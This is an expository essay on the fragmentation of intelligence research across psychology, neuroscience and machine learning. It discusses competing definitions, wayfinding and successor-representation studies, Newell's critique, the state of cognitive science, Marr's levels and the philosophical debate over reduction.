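# Why the lack of a unifying theory of intelligence holds back research on brains and machines

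## What psychology, neuroscience and machine learning mean by intelligence

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is a person's ability to learn, reason and cope with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century. Neuroscientists look for the brain activity that makes it possible, and machine learning researchers try to produce it in machines, using programs that improve with data. The three groups share much of their vocabulary, including the word "intelligence", but they have no common theory, meaning a set of general claims that predict what will happen in many cases, including ones nobody has examined yet.

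Some researchers think disagreement over what intelligence means slows their progress. The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, expect disagreement over concepts to hold a science back where it fragments research, impedes a unified theory and makes it harder for researchers to understand one another. Researchers use the word "intelligence" for at least four things: differences between people in test scores, the mental processes behind competent behaviour, the brain activity that produces such behaviour, and success across many tasks, whoever or whatever achieves it.

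On someone's first day working in a large hospital, a colleague walks them from the entrance to the ward, and from the ward to the canteen. A week later they go straight from the canteen to the entrance, along corridors nobody has shown them. What about this shortcut needs explaining?

### Differences between people

For a specialist in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and analyses mental tests, the puzzle is why this newcomer found the shortcut when another, after the same tour, still walks back through the ward. Topete, He and Hegarty (2025), in *Learning the layout of different environments*, put 88 students in nearly this position on a desktop computer. The students learned a virtual campus and a grid-like indoor maze. They then pointed towards landmarks, placed the landmarks on a blank map and tried to walk the shortest way between them. The walking score was

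$$\text{excess distance} = \frac{d_A - d_S}{d_S}$$

where $d_A$ is the distance the student walked and $d_S$ the shortest possible one. Someone who walks 150 metres where 100 would do scores 0.5.

These researchers collect scores from many people and look for patterns in how the scores correlate. Topete and colleagues found that pointing, map-making and walking seemed to reflect one ability. Learning indoors and learning outdoors were somewhat distinct, though both also drew heavily on something common. Their sample was only just above the 85 people they had calculated they needed. Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, had a much larger sample of 2,660 twins aged 19 to 22, who took six tests of orientation in a virtual world. One factor, an unobserved quantity that statisticians infer from correlations,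 explained between 32 and 57 per cent of the variance in each test. By comparing twins, the team estimated that genetic differences accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in this factor, with a wide margin of 41 to 91 per cent.

Psychometrics explains test scores by tracing them to a factor, and that factor to genes and circumstances. It doesn't explain how a person carries out a task, such as finding the canteen. The g factor, which summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests, comes from the same kind of analysis. As Gignac and Szodorai recount, the psychologist Arthur Jensen therefore held that g is not a psychological process at all. Hermann Ebbinghaus could discover laws of memory by experimenting on himself, but a researcher couldn't find g by studying only one person, because it depends on differences between people.

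### Mental processes

Cognitive psychologists can study a single newcomer to a building to find out what that person has learned and how they use it. The newcomer may have learned a route, which is a remembered sequence of views and turns; a graph, which records which places connect but not how far apart they are; or survey knowledge, which includes distances and directions, like a map. Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren argue that a graph is enough to work out a new way through a building, a claim that Topete and colleagues set out to test. Pointing through the walls toward the entrance may require more than a graph.

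The data are the choices and errors on each trial. A result is a pattern of behaviour that one procedure predicts better than the alternatives do, and that procedure is the explanation. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) gave the same problem to 18 people in virtual-reality headsets, nine rats in a physical maze and a set of simulated learners. Each had to reach a hidden goal on a ten-by-ten grid with sections removed to force detours. There were 25 layouts, with ten trials on each.

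The simulated learners followed three procedures. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out at each place. This is cheap, but when a barrier blocked the usual way these learners tended to hang about in the same region and fail. A model-based learner keeps a record of how places connect and searches through possible routes, which is flexible and takes a lot of computation. In between lies the successor representation. Here the learner stores, for every place $i$, how much time it can expect to spend at every other place $j$, counting the near future for more than the distant future. Call that number $M_{ij}$, and let $r_j$ be the reward at place $j$. The value of standing at $i$ is then

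$$V_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, r_j$$

If the canteen moves, only the $r_j$ change. If a corridor closes, the learner has to correct $M$ through experience, but it doesn't need to search every route.

The successor representation gave the best fit on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. People's paths also showed some features of route-searching early on in a new layout. The comparison shows only which of the three procedures fits best, and people may well use a mixture or something else.

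### Brain activity

A neuroscientist asks which cells make the shortcut possible and how. The data are brain scans, recordings from neurons and the effects of brain damage. Much of the work concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. It contains place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

Some results in this field are correlations much like those in psychometrics. The review *Wayfinding in Interior Environments* describes a comparison in which people who rated themselves good navigators had more grey matter in a region beside the right hippocampus, while poor navigators had more in the right caudate nucleus. This locates a difference but does not explain the shortcut, because it doesn't show what the extra tissue does or whether it came before or after the skill.

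A neural explanation has to specify cells, connections and the rules by which connections change. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* treats the successor representation, which began as an algorithm, as something the hippocampus might learn. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* connected a simulated circuit of this kind to a simulated animal. Over 1,000 attempts, the animal went from wandering to travelling fairly directly towards the reward, and the layer holding the predictive map was essential to solving the task. The simulation shows that such a circuit could solve the task, but establishing that real brains use one requires recordings and interventions in them.

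### Success across tasks

Machine learning researchers usually start by dividing the world into an agent and an environment. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether it is an animal, a person or a program. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar or nothing is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one head. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good agent will notice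 after a while and switch.

The hospital example fits the same scheme. The observation is the view down the corridor, the actions are turning and walking, and the reward might be 1 on reaching the entrance and 0 everywhere else. Legg and Hutter stress that none of this specifies how the agent works inside, so it could be a program or a person pushing buttons. Machine-learning researchers want to know how well the agent does in this building, in other buildings, and in unrelated tasks. Their data are scores on tasks, and their results are comparisons between agents. They usually explain a result by identifying what in the design or training raises the scores.

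Researchers disagree about what the scores are evidence of. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate two views. On one, which they call generality, intelligence simply is breadth of performance. On the other, realism, it is a hidden property that produces the breadth. They prefer generality, and define it as the average

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

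where $f_M(t)$ is the score of system $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ specifies how often each task comes up. Their evidence includes the finding that language models, programs trained on text to predict what comes next, rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles, a well-known intelligence benchmark, than on LMArena, which records which answers people prefer. That is a good reason not to choose an assistant by its puzzle scores. It is a weaker reason to give up on a hidden property, since people may prefer an answer for its style. And somebody still has to choose $Q$. A $Q$ full of hospitals and a $Q$ full of algebra will rank the same agents differently.

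### Seventy definitions

In the 1980s, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts on human intelligence to define it and got two dozen definitions. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. They thought some of this variety was only apparent. Across the list, they found that intelligence is a property an individual has in dealing with an environment, that it is related to success at some goal, and that it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed as a formula.

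A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. In their synthesis of definitions, Legg and Hutter reply that these are capacities, and that intelligence is their effect, which other capacities might produce equally well. Many of the definitions are compatible with this view, but some are not.

The psychologists Jensen and Anne Anastasi gave contradictory definitions of intelligence. Jensen defined it as a general factor running through every type of performance. Anastasi denied that it is a single ability and called it a composite of the several functions a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture.

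V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", whereas Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". A hospital porter with twenty years' experience possesses more knowledge of the job than a newcomer, but may be less able to acquire new abilities. Legg and Hutter raise the same difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They treat it as a question of time scale and favor adapting quickly, which is a reasonable choice between the definitions but does not reconcile them. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), connects this old split with two views of the mind, as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms or as a general capacity to turn experience into skill.

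Edwin Boring remarked in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Taken literally, this definition rules out asking whether a test measures intelligence well, and it implies that a creature has no intelligence if nobody has written a test for it. It conflicts with every definition that allows a test to be wrong.

### One definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai tried to write definitions that psychologists and computer scientists could both use. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do so through computational algorithms. For measurement, they replace the novel goal with a novel standardised task that has objectively correct answers.

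The most important word in the definition is "novel". Without it, they argue, intelligence would be confused with expertise and with achievement, which is what instruction and practice produce in a subject. Their best illustration is memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven. Two students who practised for some 250 hours reached 68 and 82, yet other research found that training people on digits did not even improve their memory for letters. Practice had greatly raised the score without any general improvement. On this view, the newcomer's first week in the hospital is a test of intelligence, unlike the porter's twentieth year.

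Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence from the systems of early 2024 better supported artificial achievement and expertise than artificial intelligence, partly because developers often train systems on the material that the tests contain. Two years later, the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, answered yes to the title question of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). The systems had changed in the meantime, so comparing the two verdicts does not isolate the effect of using different definitions. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption behind this question, that intelligence falls on a scale with a human level, because they expect machines to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

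The joint definition has two difficulties of its own. Novelty depends on what the agent has met before, which a researcher can ask a student about but can only check for a language model by searching an enormous amount of training text. The clause about mechanism is odder because it makes human and artificial intelligence different in kind by definition, although de Cothi and colleagues described human wayfinding quite successfully with an algorithm.

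The definition they propose for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even further from common usage. Computer scientists mostly use the term for a machine with human-level or very broad abilities. Gignac and Szodorai, following the psychometric model, define it as the variance that many AI systems share across many tasks. By this definition, a single machine could not have AGI, however capable it was, though a population of weak machines might show it clearly.

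### Definition, measure, model and theory

Several of these disputes come from confusing definitions, measures and models. A definition states what a word covers. A measure is a procedure that assigns a number, such as calculating excess distance in wayfinding. A model is a mathematical or computational description of one system or task, such as the successor-representation learner in the maze, and it may or may not rest on a theory.

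Boring deliberately used a measure of intelligence as its definition, and others have done the same without meaning to. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess once stood in for thinking, then lost much of its importance in discussions of intelligence after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but it is also what we would expect if chess had only ever been a measure, and one that a machine could satisfy by a method nobody had in mind when they adopted it.

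A definition can also be mistaken for a theory. If we define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, we still cannot predict whether the newcomer will find the shortcut, or how long it will take. The factor that Malanchini and colleagues extracted from their six tests does support some predictions, since a person who does well on five of the tests will probably do well on the sixth. But it is a statistical model of differences in one population, and the correlations alone cannot establish that it causes good navigation.

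The successor representation is the hardest case because all three fields use it. Psychologists fit it to behaviour, and neuroscientists fit it to the hippocampus. In *Neural network based successor representations to form cognitive maps of space*, an artificial network trained with rewards on a copy of a rodent maze developed activity closely resembling that of place cells. A theory would have to add to this shared model general claims that predict which animals or machines will learn such a map, in what surroundings, and when they will search through routes instead.

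## How divided the study of intelligence is

Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers can share a model, such as the successor representation, while most of their findings remain unconnected. The fields are also divided internally. The best-known complaint about these divisions, made in 1973, concerned a single branch of psychology whose members already agreed on a great deal.

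### Twenty questions with nature

Allen Newell, who worked in both artificial intelligence and psychology, had the job of commenting on all the papers at a symposium on visual information processing. He admired them but couldn't put them together, and he tried to explain why in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973). In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that experimental psychologists were studying, including the moon illusion and the extra time people take over negative sentences. He counted only those with at least one follow-up study that he knew of. He also listed 24 either/or questions that guided the experiments, such as whether the mind handles several things in parallel or one after another, and whether we forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere with them.

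Newell thought psychologists were studying the mind as if they were playing twenty questions, trying to settle one question and then moving on to the next. In the game, a good question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can single out one object in about a million. In psychology, the questions stayed open. Newell took an example from a journal he had just received. Listeners who hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three others in the right find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. In 1958 Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between channels. Hundreds of papers later, Wingfield and Byrnes proposed that the order of reporting matters only because it changes how long each item decays in memory before it is reported. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident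 that their paper would not end the argument.

Newell saw two causes. The first is that people can do the same task by different methods, and an experimenter who doesn't know which method someone used can easily misread the result. Suppose ten people each master a task in a single step, one on the first attempt, one on the second and so on. Their average score rises by ten points with each attempt, which looks like gradual learning even though nobody learned gradually. The second cause concerns what Newell called the control structure, the rules that determine which mental operation comes next. Psychologists need to know it to work out which methods a person could use. Without it, a theorist can always think up another sequence of steps that fits the data.

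The other cause was how psychologists used each other's work. They kept an experiment's conclusion, such as "serial" or "parallel", but dropped the details that would show whether two experiments were comparable. A new result could then refute one conclusion without having to fit the rest.

Newell wanted models complete enough to perform the task themselves, a long joint study of a single complex task such as chess, or one program that could do many different experimental tasks. In 1990 he developed the last idea into a call for unified theories of cognition. He praised a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply 17 by 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model needed half a dozen or more quantities, including the time it takes to move a number in and out of memory. Dansereau measured each in a separate small experiment instead of adjusting them until the model fitted, so all the experiments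 had to agree.

Newell admitted that he was caricaturing, and he did not count how many questions psychologists had resolved. Still, he gave them until 1992, the year he expected to retire, and at least one item on his list was still unresolved decades later. Schunn (2019) points out in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* that cognitive psychologists still do not agree on whether decay or interference is the main cause of forgetting.

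The speakers at the symposium all regarded people as processors of information, and Newell said outright that the lack of a common outlook was not why their findings failed to build on one another. The outlook they shared was too loose for a finding about memory to rule anything out in a model of perception. Newell thought artificial intelligence was doing better at building on earlier work, since new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more.

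### A census of cognitive science

Scholars founded cognitive science roughly to bring these fields together, so any convergence should be visible there. In *From unified to specific theories of cognition*, van der Velde (2023) traces it to the 1950s, when psychologists turned from behaviourism to mental processes, and artificial intelligence and modern linguistics were beginning. Researchers in all three areas could treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols. By 1978, a report for the Sloan Foundation listed six member disciplines, adding neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology.

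In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Núñez, Allen and colleagues examined whether the disciplines of cognitive science had merged into a coherent field. They looked at the affiliations of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, the citations linking it to other journals, the subjects of cognitive science faculty's doctorates, and the courses required of undergraduates. They concluded that the disciplines had never merged and that psychology had largely absorbed the field.

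Goldrick (2025), in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, reproduces figures on cognitive science degrees to argue for better teaching. Of 33 North American institutions offering a bachelor's degree in cognitive science, only eight drew more than half of the required coursework from courses explicitly about cognitive science, and seven required no such course. No single subject, including psychology, appeared in more than 80 per cent of the institutions' core requirements, and anthropology appeared in none.

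Later counts of authorship agree on the direction but differ in size because they measure different things. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, found that psychology departments supplied 57 per cent of first authors in two leading cognitive science journals from 2012 to 2022 and 50 per cent in the Cognitive Science Society's conference proceedings, compared with 59 per cent in a comparison group of psychology journals. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, reports Richard Cooper's count of the fields that authors listed when they submitted papers to *Cognitive Science*. Between 2002–2006 and 2015–2019, psychology fell slightly, from 78.0 to 70.7 per cent of submissions, while artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent. So the researchers building intelligent machines were leaving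 the one journal designed to bring them together with psychologists. Gentner suggests this is because many of them now work in industry on projects that don't require them to think about the nature of cognition.

Gentner accepts the imbalance and regrets it, but denies that the lack of a single theory is a failure. She asked two of the field's founders, Don Norman and Allan Collins, whether they had meant it to have one. Norman replied that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that physics and biology don't have a single view of their subjects either. Both men were recalling intentions from forty years earlier. Her better argument is that the field's journal published the connectionists in the 1980s because the field had not committed itself to a fixed framework. Connectionists, who model thought with networks of simple units, were challenging the assumption that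 the mind works on symbols. This is a good reason not to settle on a theory too soon, but a theory that accommodated both camps might still have been worth having.

Schunn objects to the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues because it grouped journals by a method that can only produce a tree, in which every journal sits on one branch. A journal with close ties to both linguistics and psychology would probably be placed with psychology, since most of its authors trained in psychology and cite what they know. He also thinks physics is the wrong standard for such a young field. Departments that specialise differently may be making sensible use of limited staff, and if they all relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt them all.

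Other measures give different results. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) found that 12 per cent of themed contributions to the society's second journal dealt with anthropology or culture, although anthropologists were practically absent from the first. But the second journal's editors seek work from outside the mainstream, so her figure reflects what they can recruit. She also argues that when one field absorbs another's idea, people forget where it came from, and the borrowing disappears from the statistics. *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community*, which analysed co-authorship between 2000 and 2019, suggests growing interdisciplinarity. *Interdisciplinarity at the journal and specialty level* (2014), an earlier study of references, instead describes two decades of opening up followed by a return to cognitive psychology. Both could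 be right, since researchers may write with colleagues from other departments while citing a narrower literature.

Counts of people, courses and citations clearly show psychology's dominance, but they don't measure how well the field's findings fit together. A field could have a perfect balance of disciplines and still have findings that fit together no better than those at Newell's symposium.

### Models without a theory

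Neuroscience is often described as poor in theories and rich in models. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compares how researchers in nine disciplines come to understand things. Astrophysics has both theories and models. To simulate a star, astrophysicists take the relations between its temperature, density and pressure from physical theory, add assumptions about its structure, and calculate how its size and brightness will change. The resulting model describes only that star, but the physical theory applies to other stars too.

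Neuroscientists have excellent models too. The equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley describe how a single nerve cell fires, and they rest on the physics of electric currents. They don't predict what a few million such cells will do when a person walking to the canteen finds the usual corridor closed. To predict that, a modeller has to add assumptions, perhaps the successor representation, and someone modelling decisions or speech will add others. When one of these models succeeds, we learn little about whether the others are right. De Regt and colleagues warn against assuming that every science must look like physics, though their own account of understanding began from the history of physics. A neuroscientist may understand a circuit very well without a general theory, but has no reason to expect that understanding to carry over to another circuit.

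### Two attempts at a common framework

In autumn 2024 the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles, held a long programme for mathematicians and people who study intelligence in animals, humans, groups and machines. The participants' white paper, *Mathematics of Intelligences* (Abbas, Alharthi et al.), describes these communities as "largely disconnected", in large part because they lack a common framework and a shared mathematical language.

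Their example of search gives an idea of what such a language might do. A bear eating berries has to decide when to leave one bush for the next. The marginal value theorem gives the best moment. If $g(t)$ is the number of berries eaten after $t$ minutes at a bush, and $\tau$ is the time it takes to reach another, the bear should leave at the time $t^*$ for which

$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + \tau}$$

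that is, when its current rate of eating has dropped to its average rate over eating and walking together. Suppose $g(t) = 100t/(t+4)$ and the next bush is nine minutes away. The bear should leave after six minutes. It has eaten 60 berries by then and is gaining four a minute, which is also its average over the whole 15 minutes. Now take someone trying to name as many animals as possible, who runs through the pets, slows down and jumps to the farmyard. Abbas and colleagues think the same trade-off may explain searches of this kind through memory. If so, an ecologist's data and a psychologist's data become tests of one equation.

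Most of the white paper shows how far the field is from a general framework. It covers ten capacities, from perception to creativity, and uses information theory for one, reinforcement learning for another and Bayesian inference for a third. The participants also ask for a formal account of how explanations at different levels of analysis relate. Their diagnosis is an informed opinion, but they had come to a mathematics institute to look for mathematical foundations. Newell's experience suggests that a common framework will help only if, like the foraging equation, it is specific enough to be shown wrong.

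The Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence (SCIoI) made overcoming fragmentation its central goal and assigned the conceptual work to a project led by philosophers and scientists. SCIoI's *Overcoming the fragmentation of intelligence research* describes the team's plans to revise the cluster's working definition so that it separated intelligence from cognition in general, to lay the groundwork for a theory covering humans, other animals and AI systems, and to use that theory to resolve conceptual conflicts between the cluster's other projects. The team also planned questionnaires on whether ordinary people regard intelligence as all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

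The project lists seven publications from 2020 to 2023. Four are by the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, on computation, representation and intelligent behaviour, and one is by Nina Poth, on learning and similarity. Of the other two, one describes a test of how language models combine concepts, and the other describes the large benchmark that includes this test. The publications are useful work on the ideas a theory would need, but none of them presents the comprehensive theory.

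### Vocabulary, methods and institutions

"Fragmentation" covers several different problems, and a theory could solve only some of them.

Vocabulary is one source of division. Núñez and colleagues point out that "cognitive" in "cognitive psychology" usually refers to one research programme, which treats the mind as an information processor, so textbooks can leave out Jean Piaget, who spent his life studying how children think. In "cognitive linguistics" it refers to a school that arose in opposition to Noam Chomsky, whose work had helped to found cognitive science. The use of "representation", roughly the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input, is also unsettled. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery discuss their finding that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain which brain activity counts as representing something. A theory could help by giving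 such a word a definite role in its predictions, so that researchers could find out if they had misapplied it.

Methods divide the fields because each field rewards a different kind of result. Cassimatis gives examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*. A linguist succeeds by predicting which sentences people find grammatical, a cognitive neuroscientist by showing which regions are active during a task, and an AI researcher by proving that an algorithm converges or runs faster than its rivals. All of them can do first-rate work without explaining how unintelligent parts produce intelligent behaviour, just as an ornithologist can predict mating patterns and wingbeats without knowing how birds stay in the air. With a unifying theory, researchers could work out what a brain recording should look like if a claim about behaviour is true. Evidence from one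 laboratory could then count against an idea from another, even if the two still used different instruments.

The study of intelligence also faces institutional problems that a theory alone would not solve. Lombrozo (2025) observes in *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education* that few universities have a cognitive science department. Goldrick describes a programme without one, which had half a faculty post and designed two of its 14 required courses for its own students. A good theory might eventually change what universities teach. Schunn notes that physics and chemistry have a settled introductory curriculum, most of it more than a century old. But a theory would not fund research. In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of a US brain-mapping programme recalls that the first map of an entire adult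 fruit fly brain depended on the lucky alignment of three funders. One paid for the imaging, another for the mapping tools and the third for the analysis. The project would have needed all three whatever theory of intelligence its scientists held.

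## What it would mean to unify these theories

Researchers who ask for a unifying theory of intelligence often want different things. Legg and Hutter wanted a common definition, Newell a control structure for the mind, and Abbas and colleagues a shared mathematical language. Any of these could exist without the others, so a critic who shows that one is unachievable hasn't shown much about the rest.

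Philosophers have argued about the unity of science for about a century, and they don't agree on the terms. Miłkowski and Hohol (2020) admit in *Explanations in cognitive science* that their choice of terms is somewhat arbitrary. They use "integration" for joint work between fields or theories that may stay separate, and "unification" for building a single theory, either of the thing that produces all the phenomena or of the principles that govern them.

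### Four kinds of unity

The easiest kind of unity to get would be a common measure, such as a shared definition of intelligence with a test to go with it. A common measure doesn't have to explain what it measures. A doctor and a steelmaker can both use the Celsius scale, one for a fever of 40 degrees and the other for molten steel at 1,600, though the scale explains neither the fever nor the melting. Temperature scales were still useful, since physicists relied on thermometers for over a century before they had a good theory of heat.

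A single mathematical principle could unify these theories by letting researchers derive known results and predict new ones. Physicists can use Newton's laws of motion and gravitation to derive both the orbit of a planet and the fall of a stone, and to predict the motion of bodies nobody has observed yet. Karl Friston's free energy principle is a candidate for this role. It proposes that living systems act and perceive so as to minimise an upper bound on surprise.

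Unity can also come from a shared mechanism. Bacteria and blue whales copy their genes in the same basic way. The two strands of DNA separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner, because each of the four chemical bases pairs with only one other. Someone who understands how one species copies its genes therefore understands much of how other species do it. Unlike a principle, which can hold for systems that have no parts in common, a mechanism covers only the systems that contain it.

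Finally, theories can stay separate while researchers learn to translate between them. Physicists call an exact translation a duality. It matches the structure of one theory to that of another, sometimes very different, theory, so that physicists can use ideas from one in the other. De Regt and colleagues also describe a looser case, from the study of river deltas, which is probably closer to what intelligence researchers could hope for. Geomorphologists and engineers were studying when a fork in a river stays stable and when one branch gradually takes all the water. Geologists were independently studying how rivers abandon one channel and carve another, and what deposits they leave behind. Early this century, researchers recognised that an unstable fork is an important part of how a river changes course. The two groups still ask different questions and have no common theory, but a result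 about forks can now be evidence for or against a claim about old riverbeds.

### Marr's cash register

Two theories of one system can both be true if they answer different questions about it. In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) explained this using the example of a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational theory of a machine explains what it does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill: someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and buying an item and then returning it should bring the bill to zero. Marr held that these four conditions define addition, but another operation also meets them. A till could write two prices in binary and keep a 1 only where their digits differ, in which case it would charge nothing for two identical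 tins of soup. Addition becomes the only candidate if we also require that a penny added to the price of an item adds a penny to the bill. The mistake does little harm to Marr's larger argument, but it shows how easily a statement of the problem can look complete and still allow a machine that does something else.

We can also ask how the machine adds. The answer has to include a representation, which here is a way of encoding the numbers, and an algorithm, which is the procedure for adding them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. With ordinary numerals, the machine can add the rightmost digits first and carry to the next column when the sum exceeds nine. Roman numerals don't allow this, which makes arithmetic with them hard.

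Another question is which physical parts carry out the procedure. Wires and transistors can do it, and so can a child with a pencil. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It played noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

These three questions are Marr's levels of analysis. A shopkeeper who says the till adds numbers, a programmer who says it adds the digits from right to left, and an engineer who traces the current are all correct, and none of their explanations replaces the others. Likewise, three claims about the hospital newcomer's shortcut could all be true: the newcomer is minimising the distance walked, is using a successor representation to do so, and is storing that representation in the hippocampus.

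Theories are rivals when they are different answers to the same question. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms, published in 1976 and 1979, for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Both were based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain uses something like the second algorithm, not the first. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. The successor representation and a search through possible routes are also rivals, which is why de Cothi and colleagues could test them against each other.

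Marr thought the levels were loosely coupled. A nerve cell has thousands of connections, which favours procedures that do many things at once, while conventional computers have far fewer connections per component and often do better one step at a time. Still, the hardware doesn't determine the algorithm. Marr compared the situation to gas in a bottle, whose pressure and temperature follow their own laws. Physicists try to show that these laws are consistent in principle with a description of the particles, without writing an equation for each one. Nobody has yet described the connections between Marr's levels as precisely, and even the number of levels is a matter of choice. Marr (1976) counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*.

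### Reduction to parts

A more demanding way to unify theories would be to derive the theory of a whole from a theory of its parts. Ruth Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the simplest example. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' rule from chemistry.

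Oppenheim and Putnam (1958), in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, hoped to do this for all of science. They arranged the objects of science in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Scientists would explain the laws of each level by the laws of the one below. Psychological laws might follow from the behaviour of neurons, the behaviour of neurons from biochemistry, and biochemistry from atomic physics. Together, these steps would connect psychology to physics without anyone having to derive it directly from particle physics, an idea they called fantastic.

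Oppenheim and Putnam offered this as a hypothesis about the world and gave evidence for it. Part of their evidence for the step from minds to cells was a design by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts for a network of about 10,000 on-off units. The network could solve any problem that can be solved by a fixed sequence of logical steps. Oppenheim and Putnam conceded that the design ignored the time delays and random errors of real nerve cells.

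They also saw that an invented term could produce an empty explanation. If we call an atom "Tran" whenever it belongs to a transparent substance, we can say that water is transparent because its atoms are Tran. To rule this out, they required explanations to use terms that scientists already apply to the lower level. A theory that traced clever behaviour to "intelligence-supporting" neurons would fail for the same reason if we could identify those neurons only by the clever behaviour.

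The best-known attack came from Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Oppenheim and Putnam had listed it among their successes, because economists explain it by the choices of individuals. Fodor considered what would happen on the way down to physics. Write the economic law as "whenever $S_1$, then $S_2$". Reducing it requires a physical law, "whenever $P_1$, then $P_2$", and two bridge laws that connect the vocabularies:

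$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2$$

So a single physical kind would have to match "monetary exchange". But people have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signatures on cheques. A physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include currencies that nobody has invented yet. No law of physics is about the things on such a list.

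Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different materials can perform the same function. Fodor thought minds were probably like money in this respect. Different nervous systems may reach the same psychological end by different means, and a machine might fit a psychological description without having any neurons. Fodor wrote that this left the old ideal of unity "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation".

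Fodor accepted that every payment and every thought is a physical event. The dispute is over whether the categories of economics and psychology match those of physics. Fodor thought the main point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms that make events follow a higher-level law, and that these mechanisms may differ from case to case. This would also explain why psychological generalisations have exceptions. A tired or ill person may not do what a sound psychological theory predicts, for reasons that are more physiological than psychological.

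Fodor attacked a stricter form of reduction than the one Oppenheim and Putnam had proposed. They required the lower-level theory to explain every observation that the higher-level one explains, and to be at least as well organised, but they allowed for higher-level terms that it cannot define. A physicist with unlimited time might explain every payment in history one at a time, but Fodor's better argument is that this physicist would miss the general laws. Economists could not state Gresham's law if they recognised a separate kind of money for every material. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, rejects the argument and finds that one of its own premises supports a form of reductionism. Miłkowski and Hohol object to the whole programme on the more practical ground that cognitive scientists seldom state laws. Cognitive scientists often write their theories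 as diagrams, descriptions or software, and it is hard to see how anyone would derive a diagram from biochemistry.

A theory of intelligence that refers to neurons faces a serious obstacle in multiple realisation if it also has to cover machines. A theory of problems or procedures avoids that obstacle but faces another. A child and a till can give the same answers by different methods, so matching answers alone don't show whether one theory of method will cover both.

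### Many conclusions from few patterns

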